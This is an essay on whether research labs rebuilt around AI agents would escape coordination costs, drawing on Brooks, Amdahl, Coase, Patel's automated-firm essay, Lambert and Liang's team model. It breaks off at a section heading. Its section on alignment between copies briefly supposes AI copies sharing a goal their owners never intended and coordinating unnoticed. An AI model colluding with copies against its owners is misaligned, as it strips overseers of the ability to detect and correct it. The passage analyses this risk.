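# Would research organizations built around AI agents remove the human coordination bottleneck?

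## What coordination costs a large research effort

Coordination cost is the time and computing power that an organization spends on fitting pieces of work together rather than on doing the work. At a large AI laboratory, it takes the form of handoffs between teams, code reviews, approvals and competition for computing power. It matters to forecasts of automated AI research, in which AI systems do the engineering and research with little or no human labor. Some people expect most of this cost to vanish when laboratories rebuild themselves around AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a code editor or a computing cluster. Others think any large effort needs coordination, whoever does the work, because its parts share infrastructure and someone must check the results and take responsibility for the decisions.

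### One change to a training run

Suppose that a laboratory is preparing a frontier training run, the long computation that produces its next leading model. An engineer proposes to do part of the model's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers in place of 16-bit ones. The run would go faster, but rounding errors might make it unstable. (The case is hypothetical and its figures are illustrative, not measurements from any laboratory.)

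An engineer spends two days writing a change. Four teams then have to agree to it: the owners of the training recipe, the maintainers of the cluster software, the group that will serve the finished model to users, and the safety evaluators, whose earlier baselines may no longer apply. They need five days to read the proposal and find an hour when all four are free. The engineer then waits three days for a share of the cluster. The test runs take six days because several smaller trials have to determine the settings for a larger one. A reviewer spends three days on the code and results, and the head of the run approves the change a day later.

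| Step | Days | Where the delay comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the change | 2 | The task itself, at human speed |
| Agreement among four teams | 5 | Mostly human limits: slow reading, full calendars, missing context |
| Waiting for the cluster | 3 | The work: other projects need the same machines |
| Test runs | 6 | The work: the larger trial needs the smaller ones' results |
| Review | 3 | Both: the change needs checking, and the reviewer is slow and busy |
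| Sign-off | 1 | A rule that a named person decides |

Only two of the twenty days go into making the change. A distinction from *Harder than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) helps describe the other eighteen. Technical task difficulty is how hard a task is when the worker already has the objective, the inputs and the authority to act. Organizational task difficulty arises when the worker must find those things, reconcile them or obtain them from others. In the paper's example, an employee has to determine colleagues' service dates after a merger. The calculation may be trivial, but the facts are spread across a handbook, a merger agreement, an outside consultant and former employees, and some of them conflict. Few AI benchmarks test organizational difficulty. The paper adds that the number of people involved is a poor guide to this difficulty, since many workers with independent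 tasks may need little coordination.

### Brooks's law

The best-known account of why extra workers help less than they should is Brooks's book on software projects, *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). Brooks objected to measuring work in man-months because cost rises with the number of workers times the number of months, but progress does not. He divided the added burden of a larger team into training and communication. Each newcomer must learn the technology and the plan, so the amount of training grows in proportion to headcount. If every part of the task needs separate coordination with every other part, n workers have n(n−1)/2 links to maintain. A team of ten has 45 links, and a team of a hundred has 4,950, or 110 times as many.

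Brooks's worked example begins with three people who have four months to do a job estimated at twelve man-months. The first month's work takes them two months. Nine man-months of work remain with two months to go, so the manager adds two people. Training them takes a month and occupies one of the three veterans. At the end of that month, five people have one month to do more than seven man-months of work. The project finishes as late as it would have with the original three. Brooks generalized, "oversimplifying outrageously" in his own words, that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later."

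Part of that loss is specific to humans, who need weeks to learn a project. The rest would affect any workforce, because expanding a team from three workers to five means dividing the job again, which discards some finished work and lengthens the final testing.

Later studies narrowed the law, and Brooks reviewed them in *The Mythical Man-Month after 20 Years*, a chapter he wrote for the 1995 edition. In Abdel-Hamid and Madnick's model of project dynamics, adding people to a late project always makes it more expensive but does not always make it later, and adding them early is much safer. Stutzke described a real project that doubled its staff after a slip and still met its original schedule. He also regarded the burden of communication in a larger team as a second-order effect and left it out of his model, which weakens any argument that rests entirely on the n(n−1)/2 communication paths.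 Brooks kept the law as a rule of thumb. Boehm's study of some 63 projects, mostly in aerospace, is better evidence for a hard limit. Hardly any of them finished in less than three quarters of the cost-optimal schedule, however many people worked on them.

The formula assumes that everyone must deal with everyone else, which good design can avoid. On IBM's Operating System/360, Brooks's own project, every programmer was supposed to see all the material, in a workbook that grew past 10,000 pages. David Parnas, a software theorist, instead recommended hiding the inside of each module and having other programmers rely on a defined interface. Brooks had called this a recipe for disaster, but in *The Mythical Man-Month after 20 Years* he conceded that Parnas was right. If a hundred people are divided into ten teams of ten, and one member of each team deals with the other teams, the number of links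 falls from 4,950 to 495.

### What the pieces need from each other

Whether a project can be divided this way depends on how its tasks relate. The organization theorist James Thompson distinguished three kinds of dependence in *Organizations in Action* (1967).

- **Pooled:** workers contribute separately to a common result. Twenty researchers can each test a different learning rate, and one of them collects the scores.
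- **Sequential:** one worker's output is the next one's input. A team has to clean the training data before the run that uses them.
- **Reciprocal:** each side's output feeds back into the other's work. A model's designers choose a layer, the engineers who write its low-level code find that it runs slowly on the chips, and the designers revise it, which gives the engineers a new problem.

Thompson matched each kind of work with a way of coordinating it. Common standards are enough for pooled work, and a plan is enough for sequential work. Reciprocal work requires mutual adjustment, which means exchanging information throughout the work.

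These definitions don't mention people, and *When Coordination Is Avoidable* (2026) restates them for AI agents. Work is pooled if no agent's steps depend causally on another's and the outputs can be combined by simply accumulating them. It is reciprocal if the dependencies between agents form a loop and feedback around that loop can change the outcomes open to another agent. *Organizational Principles Enable Collective Intelligence in Embodied AI* (2026) applies the pooled and sequential kinds in ORCH, a system that organizes teams of agents on missions such as drone reconnaissance. Drones can search separate regions at the same time, but even this easy case requires some coordination to divide the map, prevent duplicate searches and combine the findings.

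The three-day wait for the cluster fits Thompson's scheme less neatly. Malone and Crowston's 1990 coordination theory, which *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) summarizes, puts shared resources in a separate class from prerequisites and from activities that must happen at related times, such as the four teams' meeting. Task dependence is a general term for the shared resource and prerequisite classes. It means that one piece of work needs the output of another, or the same scarce resource, no matter who does the work.

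### Amdahl's law

Prerequisites set a minimum time for a project. The standard formula for that minimum comes from computer design, where Amdahl (1967) argued for single-processor machines over those with many processors. He estimated that data-management housekeeping made up about 40 percent of the instructions executed in production runs, and it appeared to be sequential. A special-purpose machine might halve that share but was unlikely to cut it to a third of its size. Housekeeping alone would therefore limit a parallel machine to five to seven times the sequential rate. He concluded that effort spent on parallel speed is wasted unless sequential speed improves by nearly as much.

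Amdahl's paper contains no equations. The law that now carries his name, in Saylor Academy's statement of it, is

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of the original time that an improvement affects and s is the factor by which that share gets faster. The remainder, 1 − p, is the serial share: the part of a project that neither more workers nor faster ones can shorten.

If AI agents wrote, agreed and reviewed ten times as fast in the twenty-day example, while the queue, the test runs and the sign-off took as long as before, ten of the twenty days would speed up, so p = 0.5 and s = 10. The speedup would be 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8, and the change would take 11 days. Agents a hundred times as fast would reduce that to 10.1 days. Buying enough machines to eliminate the queue would save more time, because the change would then take 8 days even with agents only ten times as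 fast.

Amdahl's law applies to a job of fixed size. In a note to the 2007 reprint of Amdahl's paper, Justin Rattner of Intel observed that the sequential part can become negligible in larger problems. Similarly, a laboratory with many agents could test forty changes in parallel if it had enough cluster time. No single change would arrive sooner, but the laboratory would learn more each month.

### Coase and the size of the firm

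Coordination also limits how large an organization can usefully become. In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) asked why firms exist if, as economists held, prices coordinate production. He answered that using a market is costly because buyers must find out the relevant prices and negotiate a contract for each exchange. A firm avoids much of this by putting people under one direction.

Why, then, does one big firm not produce everything? Coase thought that as a firm grows, each additional transaction may cost more to organize, its head may make more mistakes about where to put people and equipment, and some inputs may become more expensive. A firm therefore expands until organizing one more transaction inside costs as much as carrying it out on the market or leaving it to another firm. An AI laboratory faces this choice when it decides whether its own staff or a contractor should label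 training data.

Coase expected better management techniques and the telephone to make firms larger. He added in a footnote that firms would shrink if the telephone reduced the cost of market dealings more than the cost of internal organization. The same holds for AI agents. They may turn out to negotiate contracts as cheaply as they share work inside a laboratory, so cheaper coordination would not necessarily make laboratories larger.

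In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) apply Coase's question to firms that employ AI agents. They distinguish competence at tasks from coordination ability, which is how well a worker's productivity holds up as the organization grows. In their illustrative model, greater competence raises output at every firm size but doesn't change the most productive size, which increases with coordination ability. They attribute the limits of human organizations to finite attention and memory, tacit knowledge that people lose when they pass work on, and private career concerns. They include these causes in the model as assumptions and say that its scenarios are not forecasts.

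### Three sources of the cost

Such limits produce what can be called human-specific friction, the extra time and effort coordination takes because of slow reading, lost context, sleep, career interests and the like. In the training-run example, it accounts for most of the five days of agreement and some of the three days of review. An AI-native research organization would aim to remove this friction. It designs its roles, records and procedures for AI agents as the main workforce instead of adapting them from human teams. A laboratory that gives agents much of its coding but keeps its weekly meetings and human reviewers is not AI-native. An AI-native laboratory might not need to schedule a meeting, because agents acting for the four teams could read the proposal and the full history of the run in minutes and reply in writing at any hour.

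Tasks would still depend on one another in a research organization built around AI agents. A larger trial would still need the results of smaller ones, and two projects would still need the same chips. Verification, which means confirming that a result or change is correct before others build on it, would also remain, though perhaps at a very different speed.

The third source is oversight that owners or the law require. Owners who have put a great deal of money into a training run may insist that an identifiable party has the authority to make the decision and is accountable for it, and a statute could require the same. This delay does not come from the task, since the 8-bit arithmetic would work equally well without a signature, and faster workers do not remove it. It can even bring back human delays, because if the accountable party has to be a person, the agents wait while that person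 reads, travels and sleeps.

Both sides can accept that all three sources exist, but they disagree about how large each one is. If human-specific friction took up 80 percent of a project's duration, removing all of it would make the project five times as fast. If it took up 25 percent, as the five days spent reaching agreement do in the example, removing it would make the project only a third faster. These shares would also change, since agents that can draft a proposal in minutes will draft many more, and each needs time on the cluster.

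## The case that labs rebuilt around AI agents would escape the bottleneck

People who expect AI agents to remove most of the coordination bottleneck object to the usual picture of automation, in which organizations stay as they are and everyone gets a tireless assistant. The fullest alternative appears in *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay by Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, two researchers on the economics of AI. It describes a company whose workers and managers are all AI systems, each able to do basically anything a human can. Patel thinks such a company's biggest advantage would have little to do with how clever each worker is and would come from the workers being digital, since the company could copy, merge and scale them as it can't with people. He gives the essay only a 25 percent chance of roughly describing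 how these firms will work.

### Patel's automated firm

A human company that wants another first-rate engineer has to find one, hire them and wait while they learn its systems. An automated company would copy an engineer it already has, without recruiting or training a new one. Since it would pay for training once and use the result in thousands of copies, it could also teach each copy far more than a human has time to learn. Copying would have spared Brooks's late project its month of training, although someone would still have had to divide the work again.

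A company could copy teams too. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay mentions early SpaceX and the Traitorous Eight, the engineers who left a pioneering chip company in 1957 to start their own. A copied team would already know who is good at what, which a new human team needs time to work out. A thousand copies could take on a thousand separate projects, which is pooled work in Thompson's terms, the easiest kind to coordinate. But a thousand copied teams working on a single model would still have to fit their changes together.

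Management is a bottleneck in human firms because one person can read and decide only so much. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, cannot directly oversee 200,000 employees, so the company has some 30,000 middle managers. Patel would replace them all with copies of one AI manager, which could write the strategy for every product and review every proposed code change. Only the number of chips would limit how much these copies could attend to. Replacing the managers would also remove the career interests that lead employees to pursue something other than the company's success, which economists call a principal-agent problem. In the 8-bit example, the heads of the four teams would no longer have territory to protect.

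Copies of an AI that do different jobs soon know different things. Human organizations share such knowledge poorly, because experts need years to teach what they know and chief executives rely on filtered reports. Patel proposes merging what the copies learn. A central AI would learn from everything its copies see, through written summaries, shared internal representations or direct edits to its weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned), and then send out new specialized copies. Copying a model is routine, but merging the experience of millions of copies without corrupting what the model already knew is a much harder technical problem. Patel (2025), in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, expected AI systems that could copy and merge all their learnings only "in the next decade or two."

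Communication between copies would be nearly lossless. Instead of writing a memo, one copy could send another the numerical states inside its network, which would eliminate slow reading, slow writing and most ambiguity. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay predicts "approximately no miscommunication, ever again," but qualifies this in a footnote. Putting a thought into discrete symbols forces the sender to compress it, which can turn information into insight. An automated firm might therefore choose to keep a language of some kind, in which case its gains would come mainly from speed and shared background.

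Computing power would still cost money after these steps. Once labor costs only the chips it runs on, the company has to decide which work to use them for, and Patel thinks Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year running its central AI. At an AI laboratory, AI managers could compete with experiments for the same machines.

### Profits and owners

Patel's last step is to copy whole companies. He takes the idea from Gwern Branwen, an independent essayist, who asked in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* why the best-run companies have not cloned themselves and taken over every industry. Branwen answered that companies vary and markets select among them, but companies cannot replicate. A new division may have none of its parent's strengths, because it consists of different people. An automated company would consist of software, so it could replicate.

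One of Patel's two main reservations comes from the same essay. Planning inside a company is fast, but it can drift from reality, and something outside has to correct it. In a market economy, profit and loss provide a trustworthy but crude correction. Branwen imagines a business that learns only whether it has gone bankrupt, which gives it one bit of feedback on billions of decisions. A laboratory's agents could likewise agree perfectly and spend months improving scores on small trials, then find that the improvements don't carry over to the frontier run.

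The other reservation is that AI managers would know everything about the company while shareholders would still know "roughly nothing," as Patel puts it. Copying may solve the principal-agent problem among the workers, but he expects a worse one between the workers and the owners. Owners who cannot judge the managers' decisions would have even more reason to insist on approvals.

### The institutional overhang

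Patel assumes AI systems that can do any job, but some AI safety researchers make a related case for the imperfect agents that laboratories already have. They describe an institutional overhang, in which AI capabilities have grown faster than organizations have learned to work around AI's weaknesses. They do not expect putting an "AI scientist" into a human scientist's post to produce an automated laboratory. Factories replaced craftsmen by breaking the craft into specialized, repeatable steps and developing new methods of management and quality control, not by building mechanical craftsmen.

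The equivalent in research would be a fleet of specialized agents, some reviewing literature while others run experiments or prove theorems. Human researchers would direct the agents, which would ask for guidance when needed. Thousands of agents might test slight variations of one idea, with nearly all the attempts failing. A human team could not afford that, but a laboratory with cheap agents could, at least where failed attempts do not use scarce time on the training cluster.

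An established organization may have good reasons not to pursue such gains. In *Transformative AI and Firms*, Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs model a firm as a network of steps that turn inputs into output. Speeding up an early step may only create a queue at a later one. For example, if agents double the number of code changes and everything else stays the same, reviewers fall behind. Larger gains require new routes through the network, and designing them takes people away from other work. Startups have no old routes to replace, although large firms may have better access to computing power. The three economists, one of whom was OpenAI's chief economist when the paper appeared, offer these points as a research agenda and do not test them.

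Patel himself doubts that slow institutions explain AI's limited effect on business. In June 2025 he wrote for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) that large companies had not transformed their workflows because it was hard to get humanlike labor out of language models, not because management was "too stodgy." By December, he was calling it "cope for missing capabilities" to blame slow economic diffusion. Both explanations could be partly right. A new laboratory should outperform older rivals that use the same models if institutions are the main obstacle, but it will meet the same failures if the models are. Patel was judging the models of 2025, and better ones would make institutions a larger part of the problem.

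### Factory electrification

The main historical evidence for rebuilding comes from factories. According to David (1990), electric motors provided about 5 percent of the power driving factory machinery in 1900, some two decades after Edison opened his first central generating stations. Their share took roughly another two decades to reach 50 percent. David, an economic historian, saw the same kind of delay in his own time, when computers were spreading quickly but productivity growth was low.

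*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how factories changed in those years. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts carried the motion down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order the work required. Every shaft turned all day, even if few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop a whole room.

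The first manufacturers to buy large motors used them to turn the same shafts. This saved them little, since the energy to drive machinery was usually 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs. The important gains came when they gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work and run cranes through the space the shafts had occupied. Many reported 20 to 30 percent more output from the same floor space, machinery and workers. These figures may be too high, since they come from firms describing their own success at engineering meetings.

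Individual motors did not become the usual system until after the First World War. Toolmakers first had to redesign their machines, utilities had to supply cheap power, and few manufacturers wanted to scrap equipment that still worked. The eventual gains were large. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, report that for about three decades American manufacturing output per unit of capital and labor grew by less than 1 percent a year. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5 percent a year, and growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups.

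By this analogy, a laboratory that assigns agents to its existing meetings, documents and review queues is like a factory that attached a motor to its old shaft. In both cases, the direct saving from a new technology can be a poor guide to what it makes possible, and an organization whose current setup works has reason to delay replacing it, even with a better design.

The electrification analogy is weaker as a forecast. David and Wright attribute the surge of the 1920s partly to a change in the labor market, because mass immigration from Europe had ended and industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers responded by hiring more selectively and keeping workers longer, so the new layout was only one of several causes. David and Wright also warn that a resemblance to electrification cannot show that computers must eventually produce a similar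 surge. People remember electrification because it worked. Motors could also turn lathes by 1900, while it is still disputed whether an agent can run a research project.

Labs may also adapt to AI faster than factories adapted to electricity. *Why I think AI take off is relatively slow* cites the forty years that electricity arguably took as a reason for caution, though its author expects AI to spread faster. A laboratory can rewrite its procedures and permissions in much less time than a manufacturer needs to replace a building. Chatterji and colleagues add that organizational know-how usually takes many years to build, but AI agents might build their own and pass it on by copying weights.

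Electrified factories also still had to work metal in a set order, and the new layout helped because it arranged machines in that order instead of along the shafts. Giving each machine its own motor required more capacity, however. A motor that served a group of machines could be sized for their average load, but a separate motor had to meet its own machine's peak. Devine reports that individual motors often needed five to seven times the total capacity of group motors. A laboratory that gave every project its own chips to avoid a queue could similarly need far more chips than one that shared them.

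### Poor fit as a transition cost

This evidence can support the conclusion that agents' poor fit with human working practice is a problem only until labs are rebuilt around them. It does not show that coordination would then be effortless. An agent may do badly today because the facts it needs are in someone's memory, or because approval depends on an informal conversation. An AI-native laboratory would record those facts and define how approval is given. An agent's poor results in a human organization would therefore be weak evidence of how it would perform in a lab built for it.

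Suppose, using invented figures, that a laboratory completes 1.3 projects a month with agents working within its old procedures. Redesigning those procedures would raise the rate to 2, but the redesign takes three months, during which the laboratory completes only 0.5 a month. It loses 2.4 projects during the redesign and gains 0.7 a month afterwards, so it makes up the loss about three and a half months after the redesign ends. In this example, the poor fit between agents and the old procedures delays the gain but doesn't lower the rate the laboratory eventually reaches.

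This depends on the redesign lasting, because repeated redesigns would have the same effect as a limit on output. If new models required another three-month redesign every six months, the laboratory would complete 7.5 projects in each cycle, compared with 7.8 under its old procedures.

The change might also be gradual. In *Looking back from 2041*, a fictional history not offered as a prediction, companies automate one workflow after another through the 2020s and 2030s. Good practice for automated companies eventually diverges from good practice for human ones, much as Patel would expect. But most countries still require human directors, and research is among the slower fields to adopt fully automated groups. For most of that history, agents that fit human practice well are worth more than those that don't.

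### What the case assumes about alignment between copies

Patel's company has no principal-agent problem among its workers because all of them pursue the same vision. Identical weights do not guarantee a shared vision, since two copies can have different instructions and see different data. If one has to finish a model on time and the other has to keep the cluster stable, they may compete for the same chips. Specialized training would make the copies differ even more.

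The human body shows that copies can cooperate on an enormous scale. In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, Branwen points out that trillions of cells work together for decades and only a handful turn cancerous. But that handful can still kill the body, and the cells' cooperation evolved through a very long process of selection that a new kind of company would not have gone through.

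The case also requires agents to be aligned both with one another and with the people who rely on them. Copies that shared a goal their owners never intended would coordinate just as easily, and the owners would be less likely to notice because no copy would have a reason to object. If owners could not count on their agents being aligned with them, they might divide authority among different models or keep groups of agents apart, which would bring back some of the handoffs that copying was supposed to remove.

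### What the case assumes about verification

A company needs to know which engineer to copy a million times. It also needs to check that what a copy has learned is true before the central AI absorbs it. In a human organization, a mistaken belief spreads slowly and some people dispute it, but merging what the copies have learned could spread the mistake to every worker at once.

The Dwarkesh Podcast essay compares the central AI and its copies to speculative decoding, a technique in which a small language model drafts the next few words and a larger model checks them. The technique saves time because the larger model can check several words in about the time it needs to write one. It is reliable because the larger model's own output is the standard of correctness. Research has no equivalent standard, so a central AI could approve the 8-bit arithmetic in a second and be wrong about whether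 the frontier run will stay stable, and its copies would probably repeat the mistake. The six days of test runs are meant to settle that question, and an AI-native laboratory could skip them only if its agents could reliably predict the results.

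## The case that any large research effort must coordinate

Some people expect research organizations to need coordination even without human staff, because research tasks depend on one another. *Teaming Up with AI* summarizes the theory of Malone and Crowston, who defined coordination as managing dependencies between activities when one or more actors pursue a goal. An actor can be a person or a program. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025), which compares language-model agents with older kinds of software agent, gives nearly the same definition, which doesn't mention people. Under either definition, the work would still need coordination if agents replaced people.

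AI research involves many steps that depend on one another. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), researchers have to design an improvement, write evaluations to judge it, build the infrastructure to test it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behavior during training, and integrate the winning ideas into a core training run. A failure at any step can hold up the whole process. The steps would still depend on one another if agents took over all of them.

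Barres and colleagues make the argument more precise by separating the structure of work from the means of managing it. The structure includes which tasks depend on which, who holds the relevant information, who may decide, and when things must happen. It creates the same requirements, such as handoffs and mutual adjustment, for human and AI workers. Meetings, rules and shared databases are ways to satisfy those requirements. An AI-native laboratory could abolish the meetings, but unless the structure changed, it would have to satisfy the requirements some other way.

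Agents that can all read a project's full record, however, don't have to ask one another for its facts. Barres and colleagues also take the division of labor as given, whereas a new laboratory could divide the work differently, as Parnas did with software modules. The general argument therefore shows that some coordination is unavoidable, but not how much. The case that much coordination would remain rests on shared infrastructure, verification and accountability.

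A laboratory's projects eventually share the same code, cluster and frontier model. Two changes that each help on their own may interfere with each other in the same training run, so someone has to test them together. Projects also compete for chips, and OpenAI says computing power limits progress and may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

**Verification.** Anyone who builds on a result inherits its errors, so results need checking, and more productive workers produce more of them. AI agents could do the checking, but the laboratory would then need a reason to trust them. They may also add to the work, because, as *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out, the meaning of their messages can drift from one exchange to the next without any obvious error.

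Knowing the right decision doesn't give an agent the authority to make it. An agent might understand the 8-bit proposal better than anyone and still need permission to change a frontier training run, because the owners can insist on accountability however the laboratory is designed.

### Lambert's "lossy self-improvement"

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, applies this kind of reasoning to AI laboratories in *Lossy self-improvement* (2026). He questions recursive self-improvement, the idea that AI systems will build better AI systems, which will then do the same more efficiently. Progress would explode only if this loop kept running without losing efficiency, and Lambert expects it to lose some. He thinks models will become central to AI development, but that more agents and computing power will bring more repetition, and progress will be closer to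 linear than exponential.

Lambert thinks the research that agents can automate is too narrow. Agents do well when the goal is a single number, such as a model's error on a test set. But a lower error doesn't guarantee a model that people find more useful, and the best researchers make many improvements work together. In post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a usable product, he thinks over 90 percent of the challenge is in the last 1 to 3 percent of performance, especially if the model must not get worse at other tasks. This is reciprocal work in Thompson's sense, because improving the model's coding might make it worse at writing, which would force another round of changes to both.

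Lambert cites as a precedent AutoML, which was supposed to automate the choice of model designs and settings when he was a doctoral student but never changed his job. The precedent is weak because AutoML's search methods could not read a paper or write a program, and agents can do both. His complaint about narrowness is also more about what an agent can do alone than about how agents work together. The complaint would not apply to an agent that could balance many measures at once, although even that agent would have to test how its changes interact.

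Lambert thinks a laboratory with 10,000 AI workers in a data center would find it nearly impossible to direct them all at one problem, because the models are so similar that they draw on the same range of solutions and because people have to supervise them. In his example, one researcher gains a lot from three or four agents working on different parts of a problem or different approaches to it. Some people, but not many, can get more out of 30 to 40, and few could come up with tasks for 300 to 400 every day. He thinks the final limits would be the intuition of the best few researchers and the time experiments take.

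Lambert illustrates these diminishing returns with Amdahl's law, in which the limit comes from steps that cannot run in parallel. His researcher faces a different limit, because the 360 agents are idle for lack of ideas, and ideas could come from elsewhere, including from the agents.

The remaining friction Lambert describes is the politics of resources. Research leaders decide who gets the machines and which ideas the company backs. He thinks better models will never remove this friction, although he says it "isn't a substantial friction." He doubts that a company would set aside billions of dollars of computing power for AI models to run experiments end to end.

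A commenter on Interconnects asked whether the friction is fixed or "just today's bottleneck." In a laboratory with no human staff, the limit on human supervision would disappear, as would disputes that arise from researchers' careers. The models would still be similar to one another, and experiments would take just as long. Chips would still be scarce, so the agents would need some way to rank projects, and the owners would probably want a say in the largest ones.

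### The novelty bottleneck

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, builds a mathematical model of a person who directs AI agents, and then of a team of such people. A task consists of E decisions. The agents can predict what the person wants in most of them, but a share ν is novel, and the person has to specify those. The person also checks the output, corrects mistakes and divides the task into pieces. Liang makes five assumptions:

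- The decisions are roughly independent, and each takes a fixed amount of effort to specify.
- Each decision is either novel or routine, and the novel share is constant.
- Someone has to inspect at least a fixed share of the output.
- The person knows what they want, and the agents have no goals of their own.
- The agents do not learn during the task.

All four kinds of human effort then grow in proportion to E, so a task twice as large takes twice as much human effort. Better agents reduce the effort per decision, but the total still grows in proportion to E. Liang concedes that this result is "essentially bookkeeping," because the assumptions already imply it.

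The assumption about learning matters most. In a task with 5,000 decisions, 30 percent of them novel, the person has to specify 1,500. If the agents learned so fast that the chance of a decision being novel was 1 for the first, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on, the person would have to specify only about nine. Liang considered learning during a task the most likely way for the framework to fail, but knew of no system that could learn like this.

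In the team version, n people share the task, each with their own agents. The time it takes is

T(n) = cE/n + βn + γτn

Here cE is the human work, which the n people divide among themselves. β is the time each person adds because the whole team must share an understanding of the goal. τ is a person's output with agents divided by their output without them, and γ is the time needed to fit each unit of output together with everyone else's. Each additional person therefore adds β + γτ to the duration through coordination, and this added time grows as the agents become more productive. Liang calls the consequence the AI-era Brooks's law: "AI agents make large teams less efficient, not more." The best team size is √(cE/(β + γτ)), which shrinks as τ grows.

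The table uses Liang's illustrative values for a task of 5,000 decisions, with time measured in days. Without agents, c is 1, β is 0.5 and γ is 0. Agents that make everyone ten times as productive reduce c to 0.1 but raise γ to 0.1, so each person adds 0.5 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.5 days. The last column shows a variation that Liang does not consider, in which agents also do the integration, ten times as fast as people, so each person adds only 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 days.

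| People | Days without agents | Days with agents, people integrate | Days with agents, agents integrate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,003 | 108 | 103 |
| 18 | 287 | 55 | 39 |
| 50 | 125 | 85 | 40 |
| 100 | 100 | 155 | 65 |

Without agents, the best team size is a hundred people, who finish the project in 100 days. If agents multiply each person's output by ten and the same hundred people integrate that output themselves, the project takes 155 days, because everyone has far more of the others' work to absorb. A team of 18 would do better, finishing in 55 days, but that is still less than twice as fast as a hundred people without agents.

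Much of this result depends on who does the integrating. When agents do it, a hundred people finish in 65 days, and the best team has about 29 members, still far fewer than a hundred because there is less human work to divide. Liang cites small startups that outperform larger organizations as evidence for the AI-era Brooks's law, but small teams would make sense even if agents had not made coordination any harder.

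Liang's model leaves out agents that pursue their own goals, so it does not cover a laboratory without people. The formula could still describe such a laboratory if n counted teams of agents. Copies that start with the same background might have a much lower β than people do, but γ would not fall to zero while all the teams were contributing to one model.

Liang extends one part of the argument to AI systems that work alone. New architectures and training methods come from a chain of insights, each of which depends on understanding the results of the one before, so thinking faster produces them sooner but adding agents doesn't. A system that thought a hundred times as fast as a person could do a year of such reasoning in under four days. But if half of that year were spent waiting for experiments that ran no faster than before, the work would still take about six months.

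To support the claim that insight is serial, Liang cites Patel's observation that laboratories would already have moved thousands of researchers onto their hardest problems if parallel work helped. But laboratories may have been deterred by the effort of training newcomers, which Brooks described, and agents might avoid much of that training.

Even if agents did all the work, they might still need people to react to partial results, because people often find out what they want only when they see them. In Liang's example, someone asks for an app that earns $100,000 a year and then realizes they wouldn't accept a legally gray one. The owners of an automated laboratory could likewise ask for a better model and then object to how the agents had interpreted "better". The agents would have to wait for such reactions unless the owners had given them a goal that a machine could check completely.

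### Could agents run out of tasks?

Lambert says the shortage of tasks "will hit the AI models soon enough as well." If he is right, adding agents would eventually stop helping an AI-native laboratory, even with no human supervisors to slow it down.

Some experiments support him. *ResearchGym* (2026) tested agents on five AI research tasks, including continual learning, in which a model has to learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. It reports that in more than 20 runs, the agents always arrived at the same recipe under different names: a small set of added weights, plus a penalty for changing whatever had mattered to earlier tasks. In *Fork-and-Flush* (2026), eight agents working independently on one research problem settled into five "idea basins" and stayed there. Differences between runs persisted even after the agents received considerably more computing power.

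The models themselves may be the cause. The survey *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) cites evidence that their ideas cluster in narrow regions and suggests that adding agents may not solve this. A laboratory could also overlook the problem. Another survey, *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), warns that each idea can score well for novelty while the range of ideas across a research community shrinks.

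A laboratory could try to make its agents more varied. *AI for Auto-Research* describes VirSci, a simulated scientific community whose best version had eight members who talked for five rounds. That version scored 5.24 for novelty, against 4.94 for a single-agent system, a small gain for so much discussion. *Fork-and-Flush* proposes copying an agent's work so far, giving each copy an empty conversation history, letting the copies run for a while and continuing from the one with the highest score. This requires a score that the laboratory can trust, so Lambert's worry about research with a single measure of success applies here too.

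Models seem to have less trouble deciding what to study than how to study it. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared models' proposals with human research papers and found that the proposals matched the papers' problems and motivations many times more often than their approaches and research plans. This is evidence that models are not simply short of topics. But recognizing a problem that researchers already work on may be easier than finding one that nobody has noticed, and an approach that differs from the human one may be just as good.

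Agents at the leading laboratories still get much of their direction from people. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday, close to the lowest level in Lambert's example, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that more than 30,000 agents were running at Anthropic at any one time. That would be enough to give 100 researchers 300 agents each, but a person did not necessarily think of each agent's task, since agents can start other agents.

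According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the work that Anthropic describes as led by its model, Claude, starts from a high-level prompt and has a human supervisor. None of the work Anthropic measured had reached full autonomy, which would require AI to identify a problem, decide what work it required, and develop, test and deploy a solution without people. OpenAI is aiming for part of this. It hopes to build an automated researcher by March 2028 that could set its own research questions, according to Fortune (2026).

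Agents may not need that ability to get well past Lambert's 30 or 40. A researcher could write ten high-level prompts and have agents divide each into 30 tasks, which would occupy 300 agents without the researcher having to think of every task. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a future Anthropic considers possible, in which people still set the research direction and a company of 100 does the work of 100,000. But 30 tasks from one project are likely to depend on one another more than 30 separate ideas would, so the agents would have more to coordinate.

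Repetition matters less on problems where results are easy to check. Another reader of Interconnects suggested that large numbers of agents could work on such problems with little friction. A laboratory could then let many of them try much the same thing, which would be too wasteful if each attempt needed a long training run.

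## Whether copies of one AI model coordinate more cheaply than people

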